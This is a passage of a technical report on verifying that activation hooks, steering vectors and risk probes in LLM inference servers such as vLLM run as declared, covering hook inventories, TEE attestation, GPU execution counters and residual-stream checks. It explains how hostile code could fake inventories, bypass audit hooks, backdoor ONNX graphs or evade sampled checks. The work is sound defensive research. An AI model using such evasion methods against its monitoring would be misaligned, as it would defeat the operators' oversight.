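A program can replace a block's `forward` function with one that does the same arithmetic and then adds a vector, without changing any hook table. Someone could also change a custom operator (a function that the model's code calls by name and that often runs on the GPU) or swap a compiled graph stored on disk.

To find these changes, a deployer has to hash everything the process loads, including installed packages, compiled libraries and stored graphs. *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes an attack on models in ONNX, a file format that stores the network's operations along with its weights. The attack adds a backdoor by editing the operations, so a checksum of the weights doesn't change. The paper likewise recommends signing the full graph, so that changing or reordering any operation invalidates the signature, and keeping a public registry of verified graphs.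 A registry would work less well for vLLM's compiled graphs, which depend on each server's settings and software versions. Zhang and colleagues take the more modest precaution of adding their capture settings to the factors vLLM checks before it reuses a stored graph. This prevents vLLM from reusing a graph compiled without the capture.

Python can also report some changes as they happen. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) introduced audit events, which Python raises when a program does something that might matter for security. The events cover importing a module, compiling code, loading a compiled library and looking up code while reading a pickle file. Python calls the functions that receive these events "audit hooks", but they are unrelated to activation hooks. Raising the events has little effect on speed. With no audit hooks installed, most of Python's benchmarks ran between 1.05 times faster and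 1.05 times slower.

The events leave a large gap in coverage of activation hooks. Under Dower's design, replacing a method on a class raises an event, so the deployer would see a new `forward` for all blocks of one type. But replacing `forward` on a single block or adding an entry to a hook table raises no event. Python lets any code raise its own events, so a deployer could make PyTorch's registration functions report each new hook. That would catch hooks left over from experiments or added by careless plug-ins, but hostile code could bypass those functions by writing to the table directly.

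*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) combines a bill of materials with this kind of live reporting. Its software agent watches for newly imported modules and libraries, compares them with expected patterns, and labels important deviations "Runtime Drift", but may suppress minor ones. A hook inventory should report minor deviations too, because changing one digit of a steering strength can change every answer.

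### When the process itself is compromised

An attacker with code in the serving process can replace the function that reads the hook tables with one that returns a copy of the manifest, so that every comparison succeeds. Dower rejected putting Python's audit functions in their own module because a single line in a startup file could have replaced that module. An inventory tool written as an ordinary Python module can be replaced in the same way.

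Python's documentation change *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* warns that malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" audit hooks added from Python. It advises adding them in C before Python starts, and removing modules such as `ctypes` that can overwrite any part of the program's memory. A deployer would struggle to remove `ctypes`, because PyTorch uses it.

Monitoring the process from outside helps only partly. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) record a model's system calls (its requests to the operating system) from inside the Linux kernel, where the program can't see the monitor. They scanned 145,000 public models, typically in about 12 seconds each, and found 41 malicious ones. A bank could screen a downloaded vector file this way before signing it, and might catch code that steals passwords. But adding one list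 of numbers to another on a GPU needs no suspicious system call, and the payloads that Ali and Case report missing did nothing visibly malicious during monitoring. A manifest signed by hardware can give stronger evidence of what loaded, though not of what the process did afterwards.

### Evidence that inventories work

No one appears to have published an evaluation of a full inventory of activation hooks. The closest work is by Zhang and colleagues, whose startup check refused all 11 unsupported configurations they tried. They also removed a capture after startup in tests covering 384 requests, and the system refused every request. It detected these removals, which the startup check could not have caught, by counting the observations that arrived in a separate record of each request.

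These results are good for omissions, but the system's hooks only read activations, and the reported tests don't include an undeclared hook or a changed vector. Zhang and colleagues also assume that every installed component is honest, which rules out the malicious supplier.

*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) tested the comparison step of an inventory for AI agents' permissions rather than hooks. It made up to three random changes to each declaration, such as adding a tool or removing a required approval, and the comparison found every change that the format could represent. Comparing hook manifests would presumably work as well, because comparing two lists is easy. It is much less certain that the live listing contains everything that affects the activations. An evaluation would have to test that by planting replaced methods and altered graphs as well as ordinary hooks. It should also count false alarms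 after routine restarts and engine upgrades, since operators will soon ignore an inventory that reports a mismatch every time they update vLLM.

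## Attestation: proving which code and settings were loaded

A hook inventory is only as reliable as the machine that produces it, and on a rented server the operator controls that machine. Attestation shifts some trust from the operator to the processor's manufacturer. The processor records which software the machine loaded and signs the record with a key that the operator should not be able to extract.

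*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, lists what an attacker could do without attestation: run the program unprotected while claiming it is protected, change the code before loading it, or run a different program that passes for the right one. A remote verifier couldn't tell any of these from a correct deployment.

### Trusted hardware, measurements and nonces

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from all other software, including the host's operating system. Some TEEs protect a single program, while others, such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). A deployer can run a largely unmodified vLLM inside one. The host's administrator can still switch the virtual machine off but cannot read or change its memory.

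When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a measurement, which is a hash of the code and data present at that moment. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and gets back a signed report containing the measurement and the nonce. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with the expected value. It also checks that the nonce matches, so that the operator can't reuse an old report. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence is only as reliable as the hardware, the manufacturer's attestation service and the list of expected values, which can go out of date.

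Software inside the virtual machine can add some of its own bytes to the report. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to include the encryption key of the current network connection. Without this key in the report, an operator could get a valid report from a correctly configured machine and answer the bank's customers from a different one.

### One attestation of a CPU and a GPU

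A large model runs mostly on GPUs, so attesting the CPU alone would leave out the chip that does most of the work. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe the procedure for an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H200 GPU. If the bank's operator used this hardware, one attestation would go roughly like this:

1. The operator starts the virtual machine. The processor measures its startup software, which in turn measures the operating system.
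2. Software in the virtual machine sends a nonce to the GPU. The GPU returns its own measurements and the nonce, signed with a key it generated when it started. A permanent identity key inside the chip has signed that startup key.
3. The same software checks both keys against NVIDIA's certificates and confirms that NVIDIA has not revoked them. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's reference measurements for those versions, and compares them with the GPU's.
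4. The bank sends the virtual machine a nonce of its own. Intel's TDX module produces a report on the virtual machine, and a separate protected program signs it with a key that Intel has certified.
5. The bank checks Intel's certificates, the nonce and the measurement. If everything matches, it releases the key that decrypts the model's weights.

In this arrangement, the bank relies on software in the virtual machine to check the GPU, and it has verified the measurement of that software. Attestation can extend to hooks in the same way. If measured code hashes a steering vector before using it, the bank can trust the hash as much as it trusts the code.

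### Camargo's receipt

Camargo proposes a signed receipt that would cover more of the serving stack:

$$R = \mathrm{Sign}_K\big(H(\theta),\ H(\mathcal{I}),\ H(\mathcal{S}),\ H(C),\ t\big)$$

$H$ is a hash function and $K$ is the signing key. The receipt covers the weights $\theta$, the inference policy $\mathcal{I}$, the sampler settings $\mathcal{S}$, the measured serving code $C$, and a time or period $t$. The inference policy includes any activation interventions, so the hash of the bank's hook manifest can serve as $H(\mathcal{I})$ here too. If someone changed the steering strength from 4 to 2 in the manifest, the receipt would no longer match the one the bank approved.

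The serving code has to compute $H(\mathcal{I})$ from the vectors, probe weights and hook code that it actually loads. If it copies the hash of the approved manifest instead, the server could load a different vector and still issue a receipt that looks right. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes this arrangement for proprietary model weights. An open-source server hashes the weights as it loads them and puts the result into the attestation evidence. The verifier relies on that hash because anyone can read the server's code.

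A receipt for time $t$ also can't rule out a hook attached after the server computed its hashes. A receipt signed at 9:00 is no evidence about a hook that someone attaches at 9:05. A new receipt at 9:10 would not reveal the hook either if the server only repeated the hashes it computed at startup. Hashes of loaded files are not enough to support Camargo's claim that a TEE "may establish that a specific runtime policy executed".

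### Why a launch measurement does not fix the hooks

Let $L$ be everything in the virtual machine at launch and $u$ everything the engine loads later. The measurement depends only on $L$, while the hooks depend on both:

$$m = H(L), \qquad \text{hooks} = g(L, u)$$

Two servers with the same $L$ but different $u$ therefore have the same measurement and can have different hooks. An inference engine's $u$ is rarely empty and can include plug-in packages, settings files, the steering vector, compiled graphs from an earlier run, and the Python functions that an application sends to a running engine through vLLM's `apply_model`.

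The measurement establishes which hooks run only if it also covers the inputs that the engine loads at startup, and the deployer blocks or logs any code that arrives afterwards. If the bank measured the startup inputs but did not block or log later code, someone could attach a hook an hour after launch. If it left the startup inputs unmeasured, a wrong vector loaded at startup would stay in place and the measurement would not reveal it.

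*Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes the same limit for attestation in general, which certifies what software is installed but does not guarantee what the device then computes. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of attestation: the hardware, the firmware, the operating system kernel, and the rest of the software. The most basic deployed attestations cover mainly the hardware and firmware. Hooks belong to the fourth level, for which cloud customers often get little or no evidence.

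*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that faces this problem. A developer wants to prove to users that a safety filter checked an agent's answers, without revealing the agent. The TEE measures an open-source wrapper program that contains the filter, and the wrapper then loads the private agent. For each answer, the wrapper obtains a signed report that includes a hash of the question and answer. The system detected all the simulated attacks, which were 10 changes to the filter's code, 100 changed reports and 100 changed answers. Running inside the TEE made the filters and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and each report added about 0.1 seconds.

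The measurement does not cover the agent, so if the wrapper lets the agent run commands inside the TEE, the agent could bypass the filter without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only inputs that cannot execute, such as prompts. The equivalent rule for hooks would accept steering vectors only in formats that hold only numbers, which excludes the pickle files that several steering libraries use.

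Their reports are tied to individual answers, which comes closer to what hook integrity requires than a check at startup does. But their agent called models over the internet, so the reports covered the filter's code but not any hooks inside the models. To cover the bank's risk probe in the same way, the measured program would have to include the inference engine.

### Measuring the engine's inputs

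A deployer can use existing tools to include many startup inputs in the attestation. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) run vLLM in a container (a package holding a program and the files it needs) inside a confidential virtual machine. The attestation covers the container images, the commands that start the containers and the storage the containers can access.

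The startup command matters for the bank because a single vLLM argument can load a class that attaches hooks. If the steering vector and the plug-in were inside the container image, the attestation would cover them too. Shiina and colleagues also make the container's main file system read-only and store temporary files in memory to keep customers' data off the host's disks. These measures would also make it harder to replace a plug-in after launch. Their security argument still depends on vLLM itself behaving correctly.

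Linux can keep a measurement log for files that a program opens later. Imamura describes its Integrity Measurement Architecture, which records the hash of each file that a chosen policy covers. The system adds every log entry $e$ to a special register $r$ by hashing the two together:

$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}},\ e)$$

Software can extend the register but can't set it to a chosen value, and in a confidential virtual machine the register is protected from both the host and the virtual machine's own operating system. The verifier receives the log and a signed copy of the register, then recomputes the register's value from the log. If someone has deleted or changed an entry, the recomputed value won't match the signed copy. After this check, the verifier can compare the entries with lists of allowed and forbidden files.

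If someone replaced the bank's vector file while the server was running and made the engine reload it, the log would gain an entry with hash `20bb` where the manifest has `93ad`, provided the policy covers data files as well as programs. The log would probably not record a hook that arrives over the network as a Python function, because the engine may not need to open a new file. It would also not record a change made directly in memory. An entry shows that the engine read a file, but not that the file's vector is the one now in use.

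Thijsman and colleagues' system blocks later changes by locking a manifest to the virtual machine at startup, and it includes the manifest in the attestation evidence. Each party's code runs in a sandbox and can exchange data with other components only through the channels in the manifest. The slowdown ranged from negligible to about a factor of two, depending on how a program used memory. A sandbox could also confine a hook supplier's code, which would receive one layer's activations and return an update. But ordinary PyTorch hooks share memory with the whole engine, so someone would have to redesign the interface first. Copying activations in and out of a sandbox on every pass could also be slow.

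### EnclaveX

Schambach and colleagues consider an insider whom a confidential virtual machine does not stop. Many operators manage their servers with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line inside a running container. The hardware keeps everyone on the host out of the protected virtual machine, but these administrators can act inside it with full privileges.

Their system, EnclaveX, therefore attests the application as well. It adds a module to the virtual machine's operating system, and the startup measurement covers that module. The module helps produce a signed hash of the application, which goes to an attestation service in a separate TEE. The service releases decryption keys and configuration data only if the hash matches the deployer's policy. EnclaveX also disables memory dumps, so the administrator can't use one to copy the keys.

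Attesting the virtual machine and GPU took 1.1611 seconds on average, and attesting the application added 0.0147 seconds, or about 1.27%. Attestation happens once, so even a much longer delay would hardly matter for a server that runs for days. However, the paper gives a standard deviation of 0.1508 seconds for the application step. One of the numbers must be wrong, because 100 timings with a mean of 0.0147 seconds can't have a standard deviation above 0.147 seconds. The test program also did nothing except exit, whereas an inference engine has far more code to hash. The researchers skipped one Intel signature check because their hardware was pre-production, and skipped any GPU measurements that their verification software didn't recognise.

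The main weakness for hooks is that the test took its measurement before any application code had started, although the design describes measuring applications as they run. A vLLM plug-in or a steering vector could load after that measurement. Disabling memory dumps also protects only against reading memory, but an attacker has to write to memory to add a hook.

### AttestLLM

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) checks the model repeatedly after startup. It is meant to let makers of phones and similar devices verify that a reseller has not replaced the model that came with the device. Before sale, the maker adjusts each layer slightly so that its activations on certain secret inputs contain a watermark. After every 100 generated tokens, by default, the TEE picks a few layers at random, copies them into protected memory and checks their watermarks.

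If an attacker has altered $t$ of $N$ layers and each round checks $k$, the chance of escaping all $r$ rounds is

$$P_{\text{evade}} = \left(\frac{\binom{N-t}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}\right)^{r}$$

If 4 of 36 layers are altered and 4 are checked in each of 10 rounds, the probability that every check misses the altered layers is 0.0071. The checks made generation 8.3% slower for models stored in 8-bit numbers and 9.3% slower for 4-bit ones. Running the whole model inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) added more than 400% to generation time in both cases.

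A small change is less likely to be caught. On a model with 32 layers, like the bank's, an attacker who altered only one layer would escape detection in 10 rounds with probability $(28/32)^{10}$, or about 26%. A 500-token answer gets only five rounds, which raises the probability to 51%.

The watermark check might miss an activation hook every time, because the TEE checks a copy of the layer's weights and the hook is stored in a Python table outside them. AttestLLM also monitors the memory pages that belong to the model's program and stops the model if they change. This is meant to catch swapped modules and LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that alter a model's behaviour. It could help with hooks too, but on a vLLM server the memory that holds Python's tables changes constantly during normal work, so this rule would stop the server almost at once. The design also trusts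 the device's operating system, and a bank that rents its servers can't assume the host's operating system is trustworthy.

### Attestable Audit

In all these schemes, the verifier needs an expected hash. The verifier can compute it for open-source code but has to get it from the supplier for a proprietary plug-in. In that case, a match shows only that the server is running whatever the supplier chose to hash. Imamura's Attestable Audit, from October 2026, is meant for verifiers who don't trust the supplier.

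A verifier can check a plug-in without seeing its source code by relying on two programs that anyone can inspect, each running in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The first builds the plug-in from the secret source code and issues a signed certificate linking the source's hash to the measurement of the finished plug-in. The second runs tests on the same source code and issues a certificate linking the source's hash to the results. The verifier checks that both certificates contain the same source hash and that the measurement matches the plug-in on the live server. This shows the verifier that the running plug-in comes from source code that got those test results.

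A supplier could treat a probe's weights the same way, without a build step. The auditing program might run the probe on a set of fraudulent requests and certify that it caught 90% of them. The bank could then check that its server loaded exactly those weights.

The supplier can still run many audits and show only the favorable results, so Imamura recommends that verifiers specify which audits they require. The tests also have to suit the threat. Imamura's prototype checks the syntax of a Python script and runs Bandit, a tool that looks for common security problems in code, but neither would detect that a steering vector promotes a brand. A library that the plug-in loads at runtime can change without affecting the plug-in's certificates, so the server's attestation has to cover it. The prototype produces valid certificates, but the paper gives no timings.

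### Which attackers each design covers

None of these papers tests activation hooks, so the entries below are inferences from how the designs work. They use the attacker positions from the earlier table, without physical access.

| Design | Plug-in supplier | Person who edits settings | Code in the serving process | Host administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement alone | Not if the plug-in loads later | Only settings in the launch image | No | Yes, for what was there at launch |
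| Measured startup inputs and a file log | Detects a changed package, but not one that was malicious from the start | Yes, for files and commands it covers | Only if the attack opens a file that the policy covers | Yes |
| EnclaveX | Detects a changed program | Yes, for settings that the attestation service supplies | No evidence for changes after the check | Yes, and keeps keys from Kubernetes administrators |
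| AttestLLM | Only if the plug-in changes the weights | No | Partly, through page monitoring | No, because it trusts the operating system |
| Attestable Audit | Yes, for properties that the audit tests | Depends on the server's attestation | No | Depends on the server's attestation |

The column for code in the serving process shows the weakest protection. Attestation removes most of the host administrator's power to tamper, which no hook inventory can do, but an attacker who gets into the measured program after launch can still do nearly everything they could without it.

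### What confidential computing costs

Attestation takes about a second, but protecting the model slows it for as long as it runs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with protection on and off. With well-configured software, a 229-billion-parameter model lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four B200 GPUs and about 3% on eight. A patched server on a single GPU lost less than 1%, while standard, unpatched software often lost 30% to 40%. Training throughput on eight GPUs fell by 10% to 13%.

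Much of the avoidable cost comes from starting work on the GPU. Each instruction from the CPU to launch a kernel passes through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds:

$$\text{extra time per step} \approx \text{launches per step} \times 12\ \mu s$$

In a synthetic test with about 181 launches per step, a step with protection took 2.41 times as long as one without it in eager mode, but only 1.04 times as long when the whole step was recorded as one CUDA graph.

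Ordinary PyTorch hooks run reliably only in eager mode, which is much slower than CUDA graphs on a protected server. In a test of vLLM with a nine-billion-parameter model, protection reduced throughput from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second with CUDA graphs and from 246 to 127 in eager mode. Graphs therefore gave about nine times the throughput on the protected server. This means that deployers who use attestation also have the strongest reason to use graphs, which can drop a hook without an error. IBM's approach avoids this conflict by building hooks into the graph. Without this approach, one extra launch in each of 13 layers, the number in IBM's published configuration, would add about 0.16 milliseconds to every step.

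Schambach and colleagues measured much higher throughput overhead from protection on the older H200, at 63% for the smallest batches and 35% for the largest. They used an eight-billion-parameter model and different software, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. Both found that larger batches can spread the fixed overhead over more work. Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation or startup time.

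### Correct measurements of a faulty system

Attestation identifies the loaded code but doesn't show that it is harmless. Xie and colleagues say that a measurement identifies known-good code only if someone has audited the source and can reproduce the build. The trusted part of their own system, which relays requests to model providers, is 851 lines long. When they planted ten violations of its security rules, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten. An inference engine with PyTorch and its plug-ins is far larger, so an audit of it would be less complete. Code that isn't malicious may still work badly. One of the filters that Jin and colleagues attested caught only 54% of unsafe content in their test, even though every attestation report on it was valid.

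The hardware can also fail. Imamura cites 2026 research in which attackers with physical access extracted signing keys from current TEEs, which would let them forge attestation reports.

The probe can also fail to run because of an ordinary mistake, without any attacker. Suppose the bank's startup script registers the risk probe after vLLM has compiled its graphs. The script, the plug-in, the probe's weights and the manifest all have the right hashes, and attestation succeeds every time, but the probe never runs. To detect this, the bank needs evidence from the forward pass itself. One source would be NVIDIA's profiler, which normally traces the kernels a GPU runs, but according to Asad and Grunseid, it turns off kernel tracing in confidential mode to avoid leaking protected data. The bank would have to build its own counters into the measured program.

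## Instrumenting the forward pass: execution counts, coverage records and consistency checks

A counter can show whether a hook ran on a customer's request only if it is a GPU operation in the compiled graph, because a Python counter does not increment during graph replay.

### Counting executions

A single counter in GPU memory is enough to track execution. The kernel that adds the bank's steering vector can increase the counter by the number of tokens it has just steered. The same kernel should do both, since a separate counting kernel could keep running after someone removed the addition. Ko and colleagues already build their plug-in's capture and steering operations into the graph, so counters could go there too.

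The scheduler, the part of the engine that assigns requests to forward passes, can supply the expected count. Let $P$ be the number of prompt tokens, $C$ the number of those that come from the cache, and $G$ the number of generated tokens. The last generated token never goes back through the network, so without speculative decoding a hook on every token should process

$$P - C + G - 1$$

tokens. Suppose a customer's prompt has 200 tokens, 120 of them cached, and the answer has 50. The steering hook should process 129 tokens and the risk probe one. The coverage record for a request on which the probe failed would look like this:

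| Point | Expected | Counted | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering hook, block 14 | 129 | 129 | none |
| Risk probe, block 20 | 1 | 0 | refuse the request |

The 120 cached tokens need separate evidence, such as a count stored with the cache entry when the engine first processed them. If a model is split across GPUs, each GPU needs its own counters.

*Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this arithmetic works on a real engine. The researchers attached measuring code to a 28-layer model and sent it six requests. A CPU counter rose by 168, or one call per layer for each prompt. The GPU counters rose by 43,176, which is those 168 calls plus 43,008 executions during graph replay. The CPU counter alone would have missed more than 99% of the executions. The counts did not change while the server was idle, which ruled out late updates.

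An earlier version had failed without raising an error. To save time, it measured one call in 64, but it selected those calls in Python code, which runs only while the engine records a graph. Each graph therefore measured either every call or none. The GPU totals did not grow during the workload, yet the run passed the researchers' acceptance check because all 28 layers had samples left over from startup. Wei and colleagues then added an execution counter on the GPU and required it to exceed the CPU's count. A deployer should likewise check how much a counter grows during each request, not its total since startup.

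The engine records a separate graph for each batch size, and a counter allocated while it records one graph is invalid in the others. The deployer therefore has to allocate the counters before recording starts and read them only when no recording is in progress.

### Refusing to serve when a count is wrong

Zhang and colleagues' vLLM system uses a step number to detect when activation capture did not run. Before each forward pass, the CPU sets the expected step number. The capture operation inside the graph copies the activations into a fixed buffer and writes the current step number into a second one. Another kernel then compares the written number with the expected one. If the capture did not run, the first buffer still holds activations from an earlier pass, so checking only that it contains data would miss the failure. The old step number in the second buffer reveals it because it does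 not match the expected one.

Each request gets an execution record with one of three outcomes. "Completed" means that every observation and evaluation took place, and "execution failed" means that at least one is missing. "Not reached" covers cases such as an answer that ends before the policy's scheduled evaluation at token 64. The system holds back the whole answer until generation ends, and sends a fixed refusal if execution failed.

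Besides removing the capture completely, the researchers dropped a single observation from each of 32 requests, and the system refused all 32. The system kept at least 96.4% of unmodified vLLM's throughput, while the same policy with an ordinary Python hook, which needs eager mode, kept 35% to 49%.

The records also helped when the researchers deliberately let the system confuse one customer's request with another's. A policy that didn't verify its execution changed 904 of 1,704 decisions and released 878 answers to harmful test requests that it should have refused. With verification, the policy refused the affected requests.

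Because the system holds back the whole answer, users can't watch it appear word by word. It could instead release each token once the checks that cover it have finished, but if it later refused, it couldn't recall the tokens already sent. The current version doesn't support speculative decoding or models split across GPUs.

Some monitoring software drops observations on purpose. Khatri's library can run a probe alongside generation and discard activations when the probe falls behind. In a test with a deliberately slow probe, it dropped 529 of 1,008 activations and counted every loss. A bank that had declared that its probe runs on every token would have to treat each dropped activation as an omission, even though the probe never stopped running.

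### DMI-Lib

A count shows that an operation ran but not which values it received. To check the values, a deployer has to copy activations out of the forward pass, which involves far more data. DMI-Lib, which Yu and colleagues released in May 2026, is built for this. It works as follows:

1. A developer places a module called a HookPoint in the model's code. When the forward pass reaches it, a custom operator copies the activations into a buffer in GPU memory and passes the originals on unchanged.
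2. The same kernel then writes a 64-byte descriptor, with the data's position, length and a "ready" flag, into a second buffer that the CPU can read cheaply.
3. A CPU thread watches for descriptors, fetches the data and pairs each item with an entry in a queue, which gives the request, the tokens and the shape of the data.

Both buffers are rings, so new data overwrites data the CPU has already collected. The CPU fills the queue before each pass, because it knows in advance which HookPoints the pass will reach. Yu and colleagues use the queue to label data, but a verifier could also use it as the list of expected captures.

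In offline tests with seven capture points per layer, DMI-Lib slowed processing by 0.4% to 6.8%, compared with 34.0% to 59.8% for ordinary PyTorch hooks. With one capture per layer, it slowed online serving by about 6% on average. These figures hold only while the connection between GPU and CPU can transfer the captured data fast enough. Capturing 325 points, including full attention patterns, made processing take about seven to eight times as long as normal.

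DMI-Lib offers a "best-effort" policy for such overloads, which stops observing some requests to avoid delaying the model. In one test, the policy cut the extra time from 692% to 56%. It suits debugging, but the unobserved requests leave no evidence. A deployer who needs evidence for every request should keep the default policy, which waits for the data, and capture less. A disabled HookPoint also disappears from the graph, so an empty record could mean that someone switched the HookPoint off. The hook manifest should therefore also list the capture points.

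Yu and colleagues tested how each capture point affects the output of Qwen3-0.6B on vLLM:

| Place | 16-bit arithmetic | 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | identical | identical |
| Residual stream before, inside and after a block | identical | identical |
| Attention queries and keys | altered | identical |
| Attention values and output | identical | identical |
| Attention scores and patterns | unreachable | unreachable |
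| MLP input, middle and output | identical | identical |
| Final normalisation and token scores | identical | identical |

The attention scores are unreachable because fast attention kernels use them immediately and never store them. Capturing them would require changing the kernel.

### Code that runs and reports wrong numbers

Correct counts don't guarantee correct values. *Ekka* (2026) collects 17 real errors in vLLM and SGLang that produced wrong results without crashing. In one case, vLLM applied sliding-window attention, which limits attention to recent tokens, to all layers of Gemma 3. Each layer would still have run the expected number of times.

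Measuring code can fail in the same way. Wei and colleagues began their study after cache data on one of their production servers became corrupted in June 2026. The server kept responding to requests, and the only symptom was that agents succeeded at fewer tasks. The researchers wrote measuring code to find such faults, but three of these probes exited normally and reported wrong numbers. One overwrote its own records for different layers, another read uninitialised GPU memory beyond the valid data, and the third was on a code path the model never used.

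Their software now inserts each probe at an exact passage in the engine's source code and checks that the passage appears the expected number of times. If an engine upgrade changes the passage, the count is wrong and the installation stops. SGLang only prints a warning when a hook's pattern matches no module, so a deployer could usefully add the same check there.

After each run, Wei and colleagues check coverage, then magnitude, then soundness, and a failure at any stage invalidates the numbers that depend on that stage. For the bank's probe, coverage means the count is right, and magnitude means the activations are about as large as they were when the bank trained the probe. The magnitude check can catch a hook that reads the MLP output instead of the residual stream. In Khatri's test on small models, correct captures in vLLM and the Hugging Face library had to agree to within one part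 in a thousand. Reading the wrong quantity gives an error about as large as the activation itself.

A soundness check tests a relation that must hold if the measurements are right. The residual stream provides one that can also detect hooks.

### Checking that a block adds up

Each block adds its attention output and its MLP output to the vector it received. If nothing else changed the vector, then

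$$e_\ell = h_\ell - h_{\ell-1} - \text{attention}_\ell - \text{MLP}_\ell$$

should be close to zero, where $h_\ell$ is the vector that the next block receives. Take a vector with two numbers. The input is $(1.0, 2.0)$, the attention output is $(0.3, -0.1)$, the MLP output is $(0.2, 0.4)$ and the next block receives $(1.5, 2.8)$. The unexplained part is

$$(1.5, 2.8) - (1.0, 2.0) - (0.3, -0.1) - (0.2, 0.4) = (0, 0.5).$$

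Something added 0.5 to the second number, and neither part of the block computed it.

The same check can confirm that a declared steering hook ran at the right strength. At block 14, the bank should find $e_{14} \approx 4v$. If $v$ were $(0, 0.125)$, the expected value would be $(0, 0.5)$, which matches the result above. A result of $(0, 0.25)$ would mean that the hook was steering at strength 2, and a result of $(0, 0)$ would mean that it hadn't run.

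The check has to read $h_\ell$ where the next block receives it, because a capture point ahead of the hook would record the vector before steering. In vLLM's Llama-type models, the check must first add the two parts of the block's output. According to Khatri, the engine later overwrites both parts, so the check needs its own copy of the sum. In models that normalise each update before adding it, such as Gemma 3, the check must use the normalised update. Yu and colleagues found that capturing any one of the four quantities left Qwen3-0.6B's output unchanged.

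The result is rarely exactly zero because of rounding. Each rounding in bfloat16, the 16-bit format common in serving, can introduce an error of about 0.4% of the value. The block does two additions, so a reasonable tolerance is about 0.8% of the value. For 2.8 that is roughly 0.02, far below the unexplained 0.5. A fixed tolerance would work badly because some values in the residual stream are hundreds of times larger than others.

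An attacker could try to stay within the tolerance by adding a small constant vector in each block. A change of 0.8% in one block would do little, but the same change in all 32 blocks could add up to about a quarter of the activation. Averaging $e_\ell$ over many tokens should expose the vector, because it remains in the average while rounding errors mostly cancel. If the rounding errors are independent, their average over 10,000 tokens is about 100 times smaller than a typical single error.

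Changes inside the attention part or the MLP escape the check entirely. Suppose a hook there turns the attention output from $(0.3, -0.1)$ into $(0.3, 0.4)$. The next block again receives $(1.5, 2.8)$, but now

$$(1.5, 2.8) - (1.0, 2.0) - (0.3, 0.4) - (0.2, 0.4) = (0, 0).$$

The check would also miss a vector added to the MLP's bias, or an edit to the cached keys and values. Finding these requires repeating the arithmetic inside the block. It also cannot detect a missing probe, because a read hook adds nothing to the sum.

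Nobody appears to have tested this check against hooks on a production engine, so its false-alarm rate there is unknown. The check looks worth trying because it requires no examples of attacks and no second copy of the model.

### Checking a few blocks at a time

Checking every block on every pass could be slow. Wei and colleagues' original measuring code cut throughput by 52.8% when it ran in all 28 layers. After they merged its steps into a single kernel, the loss was 10.16% for all layers and 0.94% for one layer, which was within the noise. A block check does different work, but its overhead would also grow with the number of blocks checked. Always checking the same block would slow inference little, but an attacker who knew which block was checked could use a different one.

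A deployer can instead check a random selection in each round. If $B$ of $M$ blocks have been altered and each round draws $r$ blocks with replacement, so that it can draw the same one twice, the chance of missing all the altered blocks in a round is

$$q = \left(1 - \frac{B}{M}\right)^r.$$

With one altered block among 32 and four draws, $q = (31/32)^4 \approx 0.881$. A 99% chance of detection requires $q^n \le 0.01$, so

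$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.881} \approx 36.3,$$

or 37 rounds. If each forward pass is a round, an answer of 50 tokens provides enough of them. This assumes that the change persists and that the check recognises it whenever it draws the right block. A hook that acts in only one pass has a 12% chance of being caught, and the earlier formula for missed rare events applies.

To test sampling, Wei and colleagues corrupted 4 of 1,024 cache entries, checked 128 random entries per round for about 17 rounds, and found two of the four. They describe this result as expected, but by their own calculation the chance of finding two or fewer was 7.2%. That could be bad luck, or the check could be slightly weaker than they assumed.

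They also raised no false alarms in 144 checks of a healthy system. This is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 2.06%, at which 37 rounds would produce at least one false alarm more than half the time. A deployer who plans to refuse requests on an alarm needs a much longer trial. About 300,000 rounds without a false alarm would show that the rate is probably below 1 in 100,000, and a busy server could run that many in a few hours.

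The random choice of blocks has to work inside a compiled graph. Wei and colleagues found that generating random numbers there makes the recording invalid, and a choice made in Python would stay the same every time the graph runs. The CPU could randomly choose the block numbers before each pass and write them into memory that the GPU reads. DMI-Lib does something similar when it chooses which requests to observe. The kernels for the other blocks would still launch, then exit immediately, which limits the time sampling saves.

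### Test inputs with known scores

A deployer can also send prompts whose probe scores it already knows. Khatri trained a probe for toxic language on GPT-2, a small older model, and installed it with a threshold of 0.5 for stopping requests. A friendly comment about a recipe scored 0.025, while an insult scored 0.991 and was stopped. Using both kinds of prompt helps because a faulty probe that always returned 0.99 would pass a test that used only the insult.

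A tester who reads the probe's score won't mistake the model's own refusal for a stop by the probe, and can also find faults elsewhere. In the bank's example, one fraudulent request scores 0.93 with the steering hook and about 0.86 without it. If the bank expects 0.93 and allows a difference of 0.01, this prompt tests both the probe and the steering hook.

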